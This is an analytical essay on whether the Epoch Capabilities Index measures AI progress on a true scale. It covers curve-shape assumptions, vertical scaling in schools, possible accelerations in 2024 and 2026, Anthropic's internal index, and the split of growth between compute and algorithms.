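Epoch AI accepts that quantities people care about may not be linear in ECI points. When it launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. Nguyen and Fithian say that an index with no outside unit is harder to interpret but can combine many more benchmarks.

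Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should define capability before calculating it. In item response theory, the statistical model determines what "ability" means. Two AI models with the same number of right answers can receive different ability scores if they got different questions wrong. On this view, the ECI's straight line means that the log-odds of success on tests like these have risen steadily. This finding is useful because it predicts scores on tests that AI models have not yet taken, but it is narrower than the claim that AI capability has grown at a constant rate.

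### Tests designed for current models

The discussion so far assumes that the equation is right for every benchmark. The most serious objection is that it may be wrong in a way that changes over time, because benchmark designers respond to the models they measure.

A new benchmark is useful only if current models score differently on it. Humanity's Last Exam excluded questions that leading models could already answer, and Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are not yet saturated. Briggs explains that school test designers do much the same, since a test that everyone passes or fails measures very little. But the children in each grade are about the same age every year, whereas AI tests get harder at a pace that depends on the progress they are meant to measure.

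A problem arises if newer tests cover a narrower or wider range of capability as well as being harder, since the fit accounts only for the change in difficulty. A narrower test has a steeper slope, and the rise in scores on one benchmark depends on the product of its slope and the rate of progress, so the scores alone can't separate the two. A climb from 10% to 90% in two years, or about 2.2 logits a year, could mean a slope of 4 and growth of 0.55 units a year, or a slope of 8 and half that growth. If designers switch to narrower tests while AI progress slows, scores can keep climbing at the same rate.

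To rule this out, the fit has to work out the new benchmark's slope from models that also took an older one. Suppose the old benchmark has a slope of 2, and that two bridge models have these scores:

| | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker bridge model | 88% | 12% |
| Stronger bridge model | 95% | 50% |

The two models are about one logit apart on the old benchmark, which has a slope of 2, so they differ by about half a unit of capability. On the new benchmark, the same half unit separates them by two logits, so the slope must be 4. The new benchmark is therefore twice as steep and covers half the range of capability.

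But this calculation relies on the old benchmark's scores following a logistic curve all the way to the top. Suppose its last few questions are much harder than the rest, so that going from 88% to 95% takes a full unit of capability rather than half. Then the new benchmark's slope is 2, the same as the old one's.

Now suppose the best models took one year to go from 50% to 88% on the old benchmark, and later took one year to go from 50% to 88% on the new one.

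| | If the old curve is logistic | If its top is stretched |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the bridge models | 0.5 units | 1 unit |
| Slope of the new benchmark | 4 | 2 |
| Progress in the earlier year | 1 unit | 1 unit |
| Progress in the later year | 0.5 units | 1 unit |

Both columns have the same scores, but under one interpretation the rate of AI progress halved, and under the other it stayed constant. If the last questions on the old benchmark were unusually easy instead, the fit would show a false acceleration.

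### Why the shape of the curve matters

The ECI can distinguish narrower tests from slower progress only because it assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same shape. The fit can move each curve left or right and make it steeper or shallower, but it can't bend just one end. This assumption lets us use a benchmark's scores near the ceiling to infer how far apart the models are, and then use that distance to measure the next benchmark.

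Without an assumption about the shape of the curves, we can use the data to put the models in order, but not to fix the distances between them. We could require only that scores go up as capability goes up, and estimate the shape of each curve from the data. Jo and Wilson mention Mokken scaling, a method from the 1970s that drops assumptions about the curves' form in this way. But then we can stretch any part of the capability scale and reshape all the curves to match, and the predictions will be exactly as good as before. Even a sudden change in the rate of progress becomes ambiguous, because it could come from a stretched part of the scale that begins exactly where a new group of tests takes over.

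Benchmark curves cannot all have the same shape, because real benchmarks have uneven mixtures of easy and hard tasks, as Sun and colleagues found. A clipped straight line fits Ho and colleagues' data about as well as a logistic curve, so the scores don't determine even the typical shape very precisely. Differences in shape matter most near the floor and the ceiling, which is often where an old benchmark and its replacement overlap.

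*CurveShift* (2026) tested whether a single scale can explain why AI agents' gains seem to move from easy tasks to hard ones as the agents improve, or whether newer agents have a different pattern of abilities. Most of the shift would appear even if agents only moved up one scale, because they run out of room to improve on easy tasks and because some tasks separate agents more sharply than others. This didn't explain an extra gain of about 0.40 logits on hard tasks, enough to raise a success rate from 20% to 27%. The result suggests that one scale with fixed curves is a good approximation for agents, but that newer agents do somewhat better on hard tasks than it predicts.

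### Could benchmark design produce a straight line?

In the example above, a badly shaped curve made steady progress look like a slowdown. It would be more worrying if the method made uneven progress look like a straight line.

If designers always aimed for benchmarks that last about two years, they would write tests that cover a wider range when AI speeds up and a narrower range when it slows down. The logit on every benchmark would then rise by about 2.2 a year. If the fit also gave every benchmark a slope of 4, estimated capability would rise in a straight line, by 2.2/4 = 0.55 units a year, no matter how fast AI was actually improving.

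The real index is better than that, because its benchmarks have very different slopes and don't all last equally long. Converted to Ho and colleagues' units, the slope is about 5 for ARC-AGI and about 2 for WeirdML. FrontierMath Tier 4 was saturated within 14 months, while Humanity's Last Exam has lasted much longer. The cancellation could explain the whole trend only if designers matched the width of their tests to the pace of AI quite precisely and the fit didn't capture that adjustment.

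A weaker effect is more plausible. When a new benchmark has few mid-range scores, Epoch AI's prior keeps the benchmark's estimated slope near the typical value, so the method may miss a real change in width. This could make the most recent part of the trend look more regular than it is until more models have taken the same tests.

### Joining tests across school years

Education researchers have long built scales like this to compare tests for different school grades, a practice called vertical scaling. *Module 31 Scaling I Overview of Procedures* (2025) explains that American states became more interested in it after the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 because they wanted to follow students' growth from year to year. A third-grader and a sixth-grader take different tests, so researchers give some of the same questions to neighbouring grades and link the grades in a chain. The ECI does the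 same with bridge models, using whole benchmarks in place of questions.

The results depend on choices that look minor. *The Impact of Vertical Scaling Decisions on Growth Interpretations* built eight scales from Colorado's statewide reading results for 2003 to 2006, varying the version of item response theory, the way of linking the grades and the way of estimating each student's ability. These choices stretched or compressed the scale enough to change how one would interpret the students' growth. But they affected the amount of growth much more than the general pattern, and growth slowed on all eight scales as the students got older.

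The choice of linking questions also affects how much growth a scale shows. Student, Briggs and Davis (2025), in *Growth across Grades and Common Item Grade Alignment in Vertical Scaling*, used a mathematics test for grades three to seven. Children seemed to learn much more each year when they linked neighbouring grades with questions from the upper grade's material than when they used questions from the lower grade's. A mixture gave results in between. The upper-grade questions also seemed less comparable across grades, so the links that showed the most growth were probably less reliable.

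A possible reason is that the younger children had not yet been taught some of the material. If so, a question could be harder for them than for older children of the same general ability. Briggs explains that vertical scaling assumes a question is equally hard for children of the same ability in every grade. Leaked questions can break the same assumption for AI benchmarks, because an old benchmark is easier for a new model that saw the answers in training than for an equally capable old model that did not. The leak inflates the new model's score on the old benchmark, which makes the next benchmark look harder than it is and exaggerates progress.

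School data also show how much a slight bend in the scale can matter. On one widely used American test, the average reading score rose by 14.7 points between second and third grade but by only 1.9 points between eighth and ninth. Ballou asks whether older children really learn so much less, or whether the scale is compressed at the top. All the questions on this test came from a single large pool, so errors in linking separate tests can't explain the difference.

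A slight change of scale can greatly alter comparisons between strong and weak students. Ballou took mathematics scores for 98,760 students on another test and rescaled them so that the typical student gained the same amount in every grade. The new scale was a quadratic function of the old one, and the two looked quite similar on a chart of average scores. To keep their place between second and third grade, students near the top of the class had to gain 0.95 times as much as students near the bottom on the original scale, but 7.9 times as much on the new one.

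The same family of methods shows growth slowing down in schoolchildren, so it does not turn every trend into a straight line. When estimated AI capability rises steadily, something in the scores must differ from the children's. But even in schools, where researchers have thousands of students per grade and many questions they wrote specifically to link the tests, they still can't agree on how much children learn each year. The ECI has a few hundred models, and its links depend on which benchmarks people happened to run, so a difference of 20% or 30% between the rates of AI progress in two periods could easily come from the scale.

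### Leaving benchmarks out

Ho and colleagues tested whether the trend depends on which benchmarks they included. They refitted the equation to 100 random subsets of the benchmarks and measured the rate of progress each time. The median rate was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the 0.55 from the full data, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64.

This is good evidence that the overall rate does not come from a few unusual benchmarks. If any single test, such as FrontierMath, accounted for much of the growth, the selections without it would have given much lower rates.

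Refitting the index to random selections of benchmarks can't detect a problem that runs through the whole set. If new benchmarks cover narrower ranges than old ones, a random selection will have about the same mix of wide old benchmarks and narrow new ones as the full set, so each fit will have the same error.

The test also measures how steep the trend is, not whether it is straight. A fitted line can have an average rate of 0.54 even if progress was slow at first and fast later. Changing to the exponential scale would change the shape of the trend in all 100 selections, so the test doesn't help in choosing the units.

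Dividing the benchmarks by a feature that might cause a problem is more informative. Ho and colleagues did this once, to see whether developers had tuned their models for particular tests. They compared nine benchmarks on which a leading developer had published a score with ten on which none had. All were from 2024 or later, to keep the two groups similarly difficult. Models looked 0.12 units more capable on the benchmarks that developers had reported. That equals two to three months of progress and could be due to chance (average p-value 0.22).

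That comparison concerns how capable the models look, not how fast they improve, and a developer can tune a model for a test without publishing the score. But the same approach would work for the objections about design. Researchers could fit wide and narrow benchmarks separately. They could also check whether the rate of improvement differs on tests whose authors selected questions that current models failed. If the rates agreed, it would be much harder to attribute the trend to benchmark design. Running more old models on new benchmarks and more new models on old ones would also help, as long as their scores were not all close to the floor or ceiling.

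### Difficulty without test-takers

Another way to deal with tests that depend on current models is to define difficulty without using anyone's results. *Artificiality's First Exam* argues that any benchmark becomes circular or soon saturates if its difficulty is based on how people or current AI systems perform. It proposes a test in which models continue a sequence, such as a list of countries in a certain order. The difficulty of each item is the length in bits of the simplest instruction that produces the sequence, plus the logarithm of the number of steps needed to carry out that instruction.

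The researchers can therefore create an item and calculate its difficulty before any model can solve it. The scale also has a true zero and a meaningful unit, since each extra bit doubles the searching a general method would need to find the answer. Across the twelve language models tested, success rates were lower on harder items, with a correlation of −0.79. The models' abilities on this scale correlated with their ECI at 0.76.

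This suggests that the ECI is measuring something that doesn't depend entirely on how people design ordinary benchmarks. But a correlation of 0.76 across twelve models tests the models' order more than the distances between them, so it can't confirm that the ECI's units are equal. The difficulty values also depend on which language model the researchers use to calculate an instruction's length. A straight line in bits would mean exponential growth in the amount of searching, so anyone using the new scale would still have to choose between a straight line and an exponential.

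## Whether capability growth sped up in 2024 and again in 2026

The record ECI score rose by about 8 points a year until early 2024 and by about 15 points a year over the next two years. Switching to another smooth scale would not remove this sudden bend. But the tests also changed in 2024, which could have produced it, so researchers disagree about how much of the bend reflects faster progress. The question came up again in late 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored well above the steeper trend.

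### A bend in April 2024

Ho and colleagues looked for changes of pace by taking only the models that had set a capability record on release and fitting two straight lines, joined at a breakpoint, to their capability over time. The best-fitting breakpoint was in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 units a year afterwards, or about 8 and 16 points on the published scale. The second rate is 1.95 times the first, just below the factor of two they had set as the threshold for an acceleration.

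Epoch AI repeated the analysis on the ECI itself, using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It tried 5,000 possible dates for the breakpoint and estimated the uncertainty by resampling the data.

| | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Rate before the break | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
| Rate after the break | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the two rates | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
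| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI compared them using two criteria that penalise extra parameters. The bent line scored better in 90% of the resampled data sets on one criterion and in about 80% on the stricter one.

The evidence is weaker than one might expect from 149 models, because only 17 of them set a record and only six of those came out before the break. The record rose from about 119 for GPT-3.5 in March 2022 to 126 for GPT-4 a year later, then by less than one point in the year up to Claude 3 Opus. These early scores are also very uncertain. GPT-4's interval in this data set runs from 115 to 133.

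METR's time horizons show a speed-up in the same year. Ho and colleagues note that Kwa and colleagues had already seen a possible drop in the doubling time from seven months to four, which would be a 75% speed-up. Epoch AI's two-line fit to the time horizons gives a smaller speed-up of 40%, starting in October 2024.

### False alarms

Ho and colleagues also tested their procedure on simulated data. In each simulation, AI capability rose steadily until a certain date and then two, four or eight times as fast, while new benchmarks got harder at a constant pace. With moderate noise in the scores, the procedure detected a doubling of the rate within two to three months, provided that progress sped up for all the models.

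Noise affected detection time most. Raising it from half the moderate level to four times the moderate level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter of them did. The size of the speed-up made surprisingly little difference.

The procedure detects accelerations quickly partly because it often reports false ones. In simulated data with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. Suppose an acceleration is initially as likely as not, and the procedure never misses a real one. A positive result then raises the probability of an acceleration to 1/(1 + 0.38), or 72%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations, which researchers should then check against other evidence.

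The simulated benchmarks got harder along a single steady trend, so the simulations don't measure how often a change in the benchmarks would be mistaken for a change in AI progress.

### Four metrics and eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, approaches the question differently, by testing which curves best predict data they were not fitted to. It uses four measures of capability:

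- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- a mathematics index built from answers to individual questions
- an index built from the second version of WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning tasks

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest-growing was a single straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Others included a line with one possible break, a quadratic, an exponential, and a pair of separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models.

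They fitted each curve to the data up to a cutoff date, initially June 2024 for the ECI. They then measured its errors on later results, mainly those from the following six months, added one more observation to the fit, and repeated the process. A flexible curve can always match past data closely, but it predicts later results badly if it has matched noise.

The researchers also tried four ways of preparing the data. One interpolated between record-setting models so that more frequent releases alone would not look like faster progress.

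On three of the four measures, the pair of separate lines predicted best. Reasoning models started at a higher level than non-reasoning ones and improved two to three times as fast. On the fourth, WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best.

Several other upward-bending curves did well on individual measures, so the data do not show whether progress sped up suddenly or gradually. A gradual speed-up could come from the choice of scale.

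The separate lines help explain why the estimated break comes five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. With data up to mid-2026, Epoch AI puts growth at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning ones. Straight lines through the two sets of record scores are about five points apart in September 2024 and, extended backwards, meet in about February. A fit that requires its two lines to meet can't show a jump, so it may represent a jump in September as a bend several months earlier.

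But the same scores suggest that non-reasoning models also began to improve faster. The highest score among them rose by only 0.3 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11 points over the next year, to 137.6 for GPT-4.5. Reasoning can't directly explain this. Developers also began to use more reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful answers) at about this time, and some of the new methods may have helped both kinds of model. A change in the benchmarks would also affect the scores of both.

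### Did the benchmarks change instead?

Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, and most test mathematics, coding or multi-step reasoning. Their average slope in the ECI is about 1.5 times that of the older benchmarks. This could have produced a bend in two ways.

First, the fit may underestimate how much steeper the new benchmarks are, and so attribute the extra rise in scores to capability. The original method penalizes large values, which compresses the differences between slopes. Without that penalty, the newer benchmarks look about twice as steep as the older ones.

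If the newer benchmarks are twice as steep as the older ones but the fit treats them as only 1.5 times as steep, constant progress would appear to speed up by 33% (2/1.5 = 1.33). That is well below the 85% to 95% that the two studies found. To explain the whole speed-up, the newer benchmarks would have to be nearly three times as steep as the older ones. We can't rule this out, because the estimated slopes depend on the assumed shape of the curves, but it would mean a large error in the fit.

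Second, the index may have begun to measure a different mix of skills. If reasoning models improved fastest at mathematics and coding, an index that relies more and more on tests of those skills will speed up, even if other skills keep improving at the old pace. We would also expect steeper slopes, because the new benchmarks test exactly what separates new models from old ones. If so, models did improve faster at some things, but a general index overstates how widespread the improvement was.

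METR's time horizons show the same bend, but they may not confirm it independently because they may share the problem. Roughly the easiest quarter of METR's tasks are single steps that take people a few seconds, and most of the rest are longer tasks from another set. Small gains in reliability have a larger effect on long tasks. A model that improves from 90% to 95% on each step gains 0.75 logits on one-step tasks. On ten-step tasks, its success rate rises from 35% to 60%, a gain of 1.02 logits. Steady progress could therefore look faster once models had mastered the short tasks, just as it could in the ECI once multi-step benchmarks made up most of the index.

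An odd result suggests that the two sets of tasks do have different slopes. Claude Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon falls by about a quarter if we count the short tasks it failed as solved. METR fits a single curve to both sets, so the curve's slope lies between theirs. Perfect results on the short tasks make the curve steeper, and a steeper curve drops below 50% at a shorter task length.

The dates do not match well, though. A bend caused by the join should appear when models' scores pass about 25%. In the METR results that Epoch AI lists, GPT-3.5 averages 21% and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 averages 36%. The leading models had therefore passed the join by the time GPT-4 came out, a year and a half before the bend Epoch AI found in the time horizons. The effect may be spread over a longer period, since each horizon depends on the whole suite, but the join alone is a poor explanation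 for a speed-up in late 2024.

### The mathematics index and WeirdML

The mathematics index is the best evidence that at least some of the acceleration was real. It combines MATH Level 5 (an older set of hard competition problems), the mock competition exam, FrontierMath and results from MathArena, which tests models on recent contests. Because the index covers only mathematics, a shift from other subjects towards mathematics can't have caused the bend.

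The fit also gives each question its own slope. Epoch AI chose the penalty on these slopes so that 95% of them lie within a factor of ten of the median, which is loose enough for newer questions to be two or three times as steep as older ones.

The index still has to link questions from before 2024, whose main source is MATH Level 5, to newer ones. In the ECI, MATH Level 5 has a slope 30% to 40% lower than those of the newer mathematics benchmarks. If the logistic curve fits individual questions poorly, the estimated difficulty gap between older and newer questions could still be wrong. But this is less likely than with whole benchmarks, which often mix easy and hard questions unevenly, so the acceleration in mathematics is probably real.

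WeirdML has no such join, because every model gets the same tasks. If changed benchmarks caused the bend in the other series, WeirdML should show a straight line, and it does. Epoch AI offers another explanation for the straight line. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on working under such limits.

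The WeirdML data also include only about a year of models from before the first reasoning models, which may be too few models to reveal a change. With the slope that Epoch AI gives for WeirdML in the ECI, a score of 30% would rise in a year to 41% if capability grew by 6 ECI points, or to 57% if it grew by 14. Individual scores often differ from the fitted curve by ten percentage points, so a handful of early models can't establish the earlier rate very precisely.

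Epoch AI cautions that the three measures that show an acceleration are all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and reinforcement learning is easy to apply. This caution resembles the second version of the changed-benchmarks argument. Both suggest that models began to improve faster at skills developers could train intensively, but neither settles whether progress on other skills sped up.

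### Record scores in 2026

For almost two years after the first reasoning models, the record stayed close to the new line. It rose from 136.6 for o1-mini to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Extending the line to September 2026 gives 165 to 166, which matches GPT-6 Astra's initial score of 166.

GPT-6 Astra's record overall score came mainly from mathematics. Lee reports a Math ECI of 170, the highest so far, but a software engineering score of 164, three points below Claude Fable 5.1's.

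Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November and scored 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra's updated score of 169. Bogaart and colleagues note that 174 is above the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra. Extended to early November, that trend reaches about 168, so Claude Fable 5.2 is about six points above it, or five months ahead.

Part of that lead may come from changes in the index. GPT-6 Astra gained three points between its first score and the November figures without any change to the model. If three points of Claude Fable 5.2's score also come from changes in the index, its lead over the trend is only about three points. Bogaart and colleagues also stress that one model is a single data point, which isn't enough to tell whether the rate has changed or one company has made an unusually large advance.

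We also can't infer from a higher index score whether AI is improving faster at open-ended work. By mid-November, Claude Fable 5.2 and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places on the ECI. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested them and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### Anthropic's internal index

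Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, the AECI. The notes page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* summarises how the company used it in the Claude Mythos Preview system card, which reports the model's test results and risks. The AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of these benchmarks are internal, and Anthropic links them to Epoch AI's public data. Few models and benchmarks appear in both collections, so according to the notes, AECI scores should not be compared directly with published ECI scores.

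Anthropic looks for an acceleration by splitting the trend at an earlier Claude model, fitting a straight line to each part, and dividing the later slope by the earlier one. The system card gives results for three splits.

| Split at | Earlier rate (points a year) | Later rate (points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
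| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The last ratio is not very informative. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview was already on METR's chart by May, so the later line covers a few months at most. The other two splits both show a roughly twofold speed-up, but they also depend heavily on Mythos Preview's score. That score is uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model, and another reasonable choice of benchmarks could have raised or lowered it.

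METR examined the trend again in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which it interviewed Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the AECI has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other choices of analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

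When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggests the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

Overall, METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

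The public index shows a smaller change over part of the same period. The record rose by about 15 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, and by about 18 points a year from then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The second rate is 1.2 times the first, but this comparison leaves out the two record-setting models of the autumn.

Whether a ratio is just below or just above two matters in practice to Anthropic. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company estimated that AI had sped up its research less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version of the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed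 the company's early warning threshold. The AECI can't show whether a ratio this close to two is above or below it, because its confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8.

### One speed-up per company

The changes of 2024 and 2026 may be the same development reaching two companies at different times. In a late 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist looks at each developer's record separately. OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, while Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025. Each company's rate of improvement roughly doubled once. The overall trend followed OpenAI's at first, and then Anthropic caught up.

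Epoch AI's scores up to June 2026 broadly support this. The table gives average rates between selected record-setting models from each company.

| | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2 points a year, from GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-4o (August 2024) | 16 points a year, from o1-mini (September 2024) to GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) |
| Anthropic | 13 points a year, from Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 22 points a year, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) |

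OpenAI's speed-up looks much larger than twofold here because its earlier period begins with GPT-4, which was a big advance. Anthropic's speed-up depends heavily on the last model, Claude Fable 5. If we end the later period with Claude Opus 4.8, released less than two weeks earlier, the rate is 16 points a year and the speed-up is only about 1.3-fold.

This is what we would expect if Anthropic made a one-time jump when it introduced a new series of models. To test this, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart of the AECI. A jump at Mythos on its own did not fit, but a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fitted quite well. There are too few models to clearly distinguish this from a doubled rate with no jump. The two lead to very different forecasts, because a one-time jump does not keep widening the gap as a higher rate does.

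### Data that could settle the question

The most useful test for 2024 would be to give the same questions to the leading models of every year since 2022. On a fixed set of questions, the slope is the same before and after the break, so it cancels when we divide one rate by the other. The main possibilities would then give different results.

| Explanation | Fixed mathematics and coding questions | Fixed questions in other subjects |
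|---|---|---|
| Faster progress in general | Speed-up | Speed-up |
| Faster progress in mathematics and coding only | Speed-up | No speed-up |
| Steeper new benchmarks, with steady progress | No speed-up | No speed-up |

The questions would have to cover a wide range of difficulty so that neither the oldest nor the newest models score near the floor or ceiling. WeirdML shows that this is possible, since going from 20% to 80% on it requires a larger ECI gain than going from GPT-4 to GPT-5.4 Pro. Similar benchmarks in law, writing or everyday reasoning would fill the largest gap in the evidence.

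Rerunning old benchmarks on new models would also help, but leaked answers could make progress appear to accelerate when it hadn't. Newly written questions would avoid this problem. Researchers can still test older open-weight models such as Llama 2-70B on them, even if developers have withdrawn proprietary models from the same period.

Epoch AI could use existing results to refit the index with only pre-2024 benchmarks, or without mathematics and coding, and see whether the bend remains. METR could likewise fit its longer tasks separately. If the late-2024 bend remained, combining them with the short tasks could not have caused it.

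Pretraining loss, a model's loss after the first stage of training, is an alternative measure that doesn't depend on benchmark design, but it would barely show a speed-up that came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning after pretraining. The Japanese news site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives some of Kaplan's examples. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but AECI scores of 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, which should make it the better model, but it scored 137 and o3 scored 149.

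The evidence for 2026 mainly lacks benchmarks hard enough for the newest models. More of them would reduce the uncertainty about Claude Mythos Preview and its successors, especially if Anthropic published the scores behind the AECI. The next few record-setting models will also help show whether capability jumped once or is now growing faster. After a one-time jump, the record should keep rising at the old rate of 14 points a year, a few points above the old trend line. If the rate has doubled, the gap above that line should widen by more than a point every month.

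## What drives the trend and how far it can be extended

A forecaster who extends the capability line assumes that whatever raised it will keep working. Ho and colleagues divide the growth into two parts, one from developers using more computing power to train each generation of models and the other from developers learning to get more capability out of the same amount. The line can stay straight if one part slows while the other speeds up, so a straight line doesn't show that both parts are growing steadily.

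### Training compute and everything else

The split uses the equation introduced earlier, C = k ln F + b, where C is capability, F is training compute, and k measures how much compute raises capability. Ho and colleagues call b algorithmic quality, but it includes all capability that training compute does not explain. They estimated k from the Llama families, then calculated b for each model by subtracting k ln F from C.

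When b rises by Δb, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). With k = 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year among record-setting models, the compute needed falls by a factor of exp(1.77), or about six, each year. A capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP one year would take about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP the next.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain, because k comes from only three families of four models each. The last column of the table is the total growth of 0.55 units a year minus the rise in b, converted into growth in compute.

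| Family used for k | k | Rise in b per year | Yearly fall in compute needed (95% interval) | Implied growth in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold (2 to 10) | 4.0-fold |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold (1 to 10) | 4.3-fold |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold (7 to 50) | 3.5-fold |

If k is small, extra compute explains little of the growth and b must explain more. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to drop it. When they tracked the models with the highest b rather than those with the highest capability, the central estimate rose to ninefold a year, with a range from threefold to fortyfold.

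With the average k, the remainder is (0.55 − 0.297)/0.168 = 1.51, and e^1.51 gives the roughly 4.5-fold growth mentioned earlier. That matches Epoch AI's 2024 estimate that the compute behind frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. The match supports the compute data Ho and colleagues used, but not how they split progress between compute and algorithms. They got b by subtracting the compute term, so adding the two parts together again must roughly return the compute growth in their data, whatever the value of k. This is why the last column of the table hardly changes, even though the estimates of algorithmic progress differ fivefold.

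### What algorithmic quality contains

The remainder, b, includes the effects of better training data, better network designs and reinforcement learning. It also includes any benefit from letting a model compute for longer before it answers, because F covers only training.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the effects of data and training recipes separately. They trained small models that combined one year's public training recipe with another year's public data, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. Multiplying the two gives a total reduction of about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

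That is far below sixfold, partly because the experiment left out reinforcement learning. The models were also tiny, trained with at most 10¹⁹ FLOP. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations help more in larger training runs. In an example with invented numbers, one network design cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵ FLOP.

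An innovation like that raises k as well as b. If k rises by 0.01, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP gains 0.09 units more than one trained with 10²¹. Ho and colleagues assumed a constant k because they lacked the data to test it. If the assumption is wrong, some of what they count as algorithmic progress depends on training runs continuing to grow.

Reinforcement learning can raise b very quickly. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists an analysis which found that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on the later stages of training a smaller model. Yet capability rose from 2.09 for GPT-4.5 to 2.65 for GPT-5 in just over five months. Under the equation, all of that rise comes from b, and it is as large as a year of the usual growth from both parts together.

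Such a driver can also run out. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of a model's training compute, increasing it tenfold raises the total by 9%. Once it uses half, a tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large.

### Less compute than outsiders thought

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published new evidence on this division in December 2026. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the technology outlet 机器之心, summarises it. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and often with much less. Kaplan attributes the growth in capability mainly to algorithmic progress.

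Outsiders had expected larger numbers. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a guess of about 10²⁷ FLOP for Claude Mythos, based on Anthropic's total computing power, and notes that this roughly matches Epoch AI's long-run trend. The guess may still be right, because Kaplan's statement covers most but not all of the models.

Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1-405B, which was close to the frontier in July 2024. As a rough calculation, if a record-setting model of June 2026 took 10²⁶ FLOP, compute would have grown only about 1.7-fold a year, which adds 0.09 units a year. The record for reasoning models has risen by 14 ECI points a year, or 0.59 units, so algorithmic quality would have to account for the other 0.50. The compute needed for a given capability would then fall about twentyfold a year instead of sixfold.

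Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Developers need it to run experiments and generate training data, which the compute figure for the final training run doesn't include. The two terms of the equation are therefore not independent, and a shortage of chips could also slow algorithmic progress. Growth in the supply has slowed. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023.

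### What pretraining loss shows about the drivers

Kaplan was replying to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models and proposed that developers use pretraining loss to set common limits on how fast they advance. Pachocki argued that the loss saturates less easily than benchmarks do, and that it gives an early warning because developers can measure it before later training starts.

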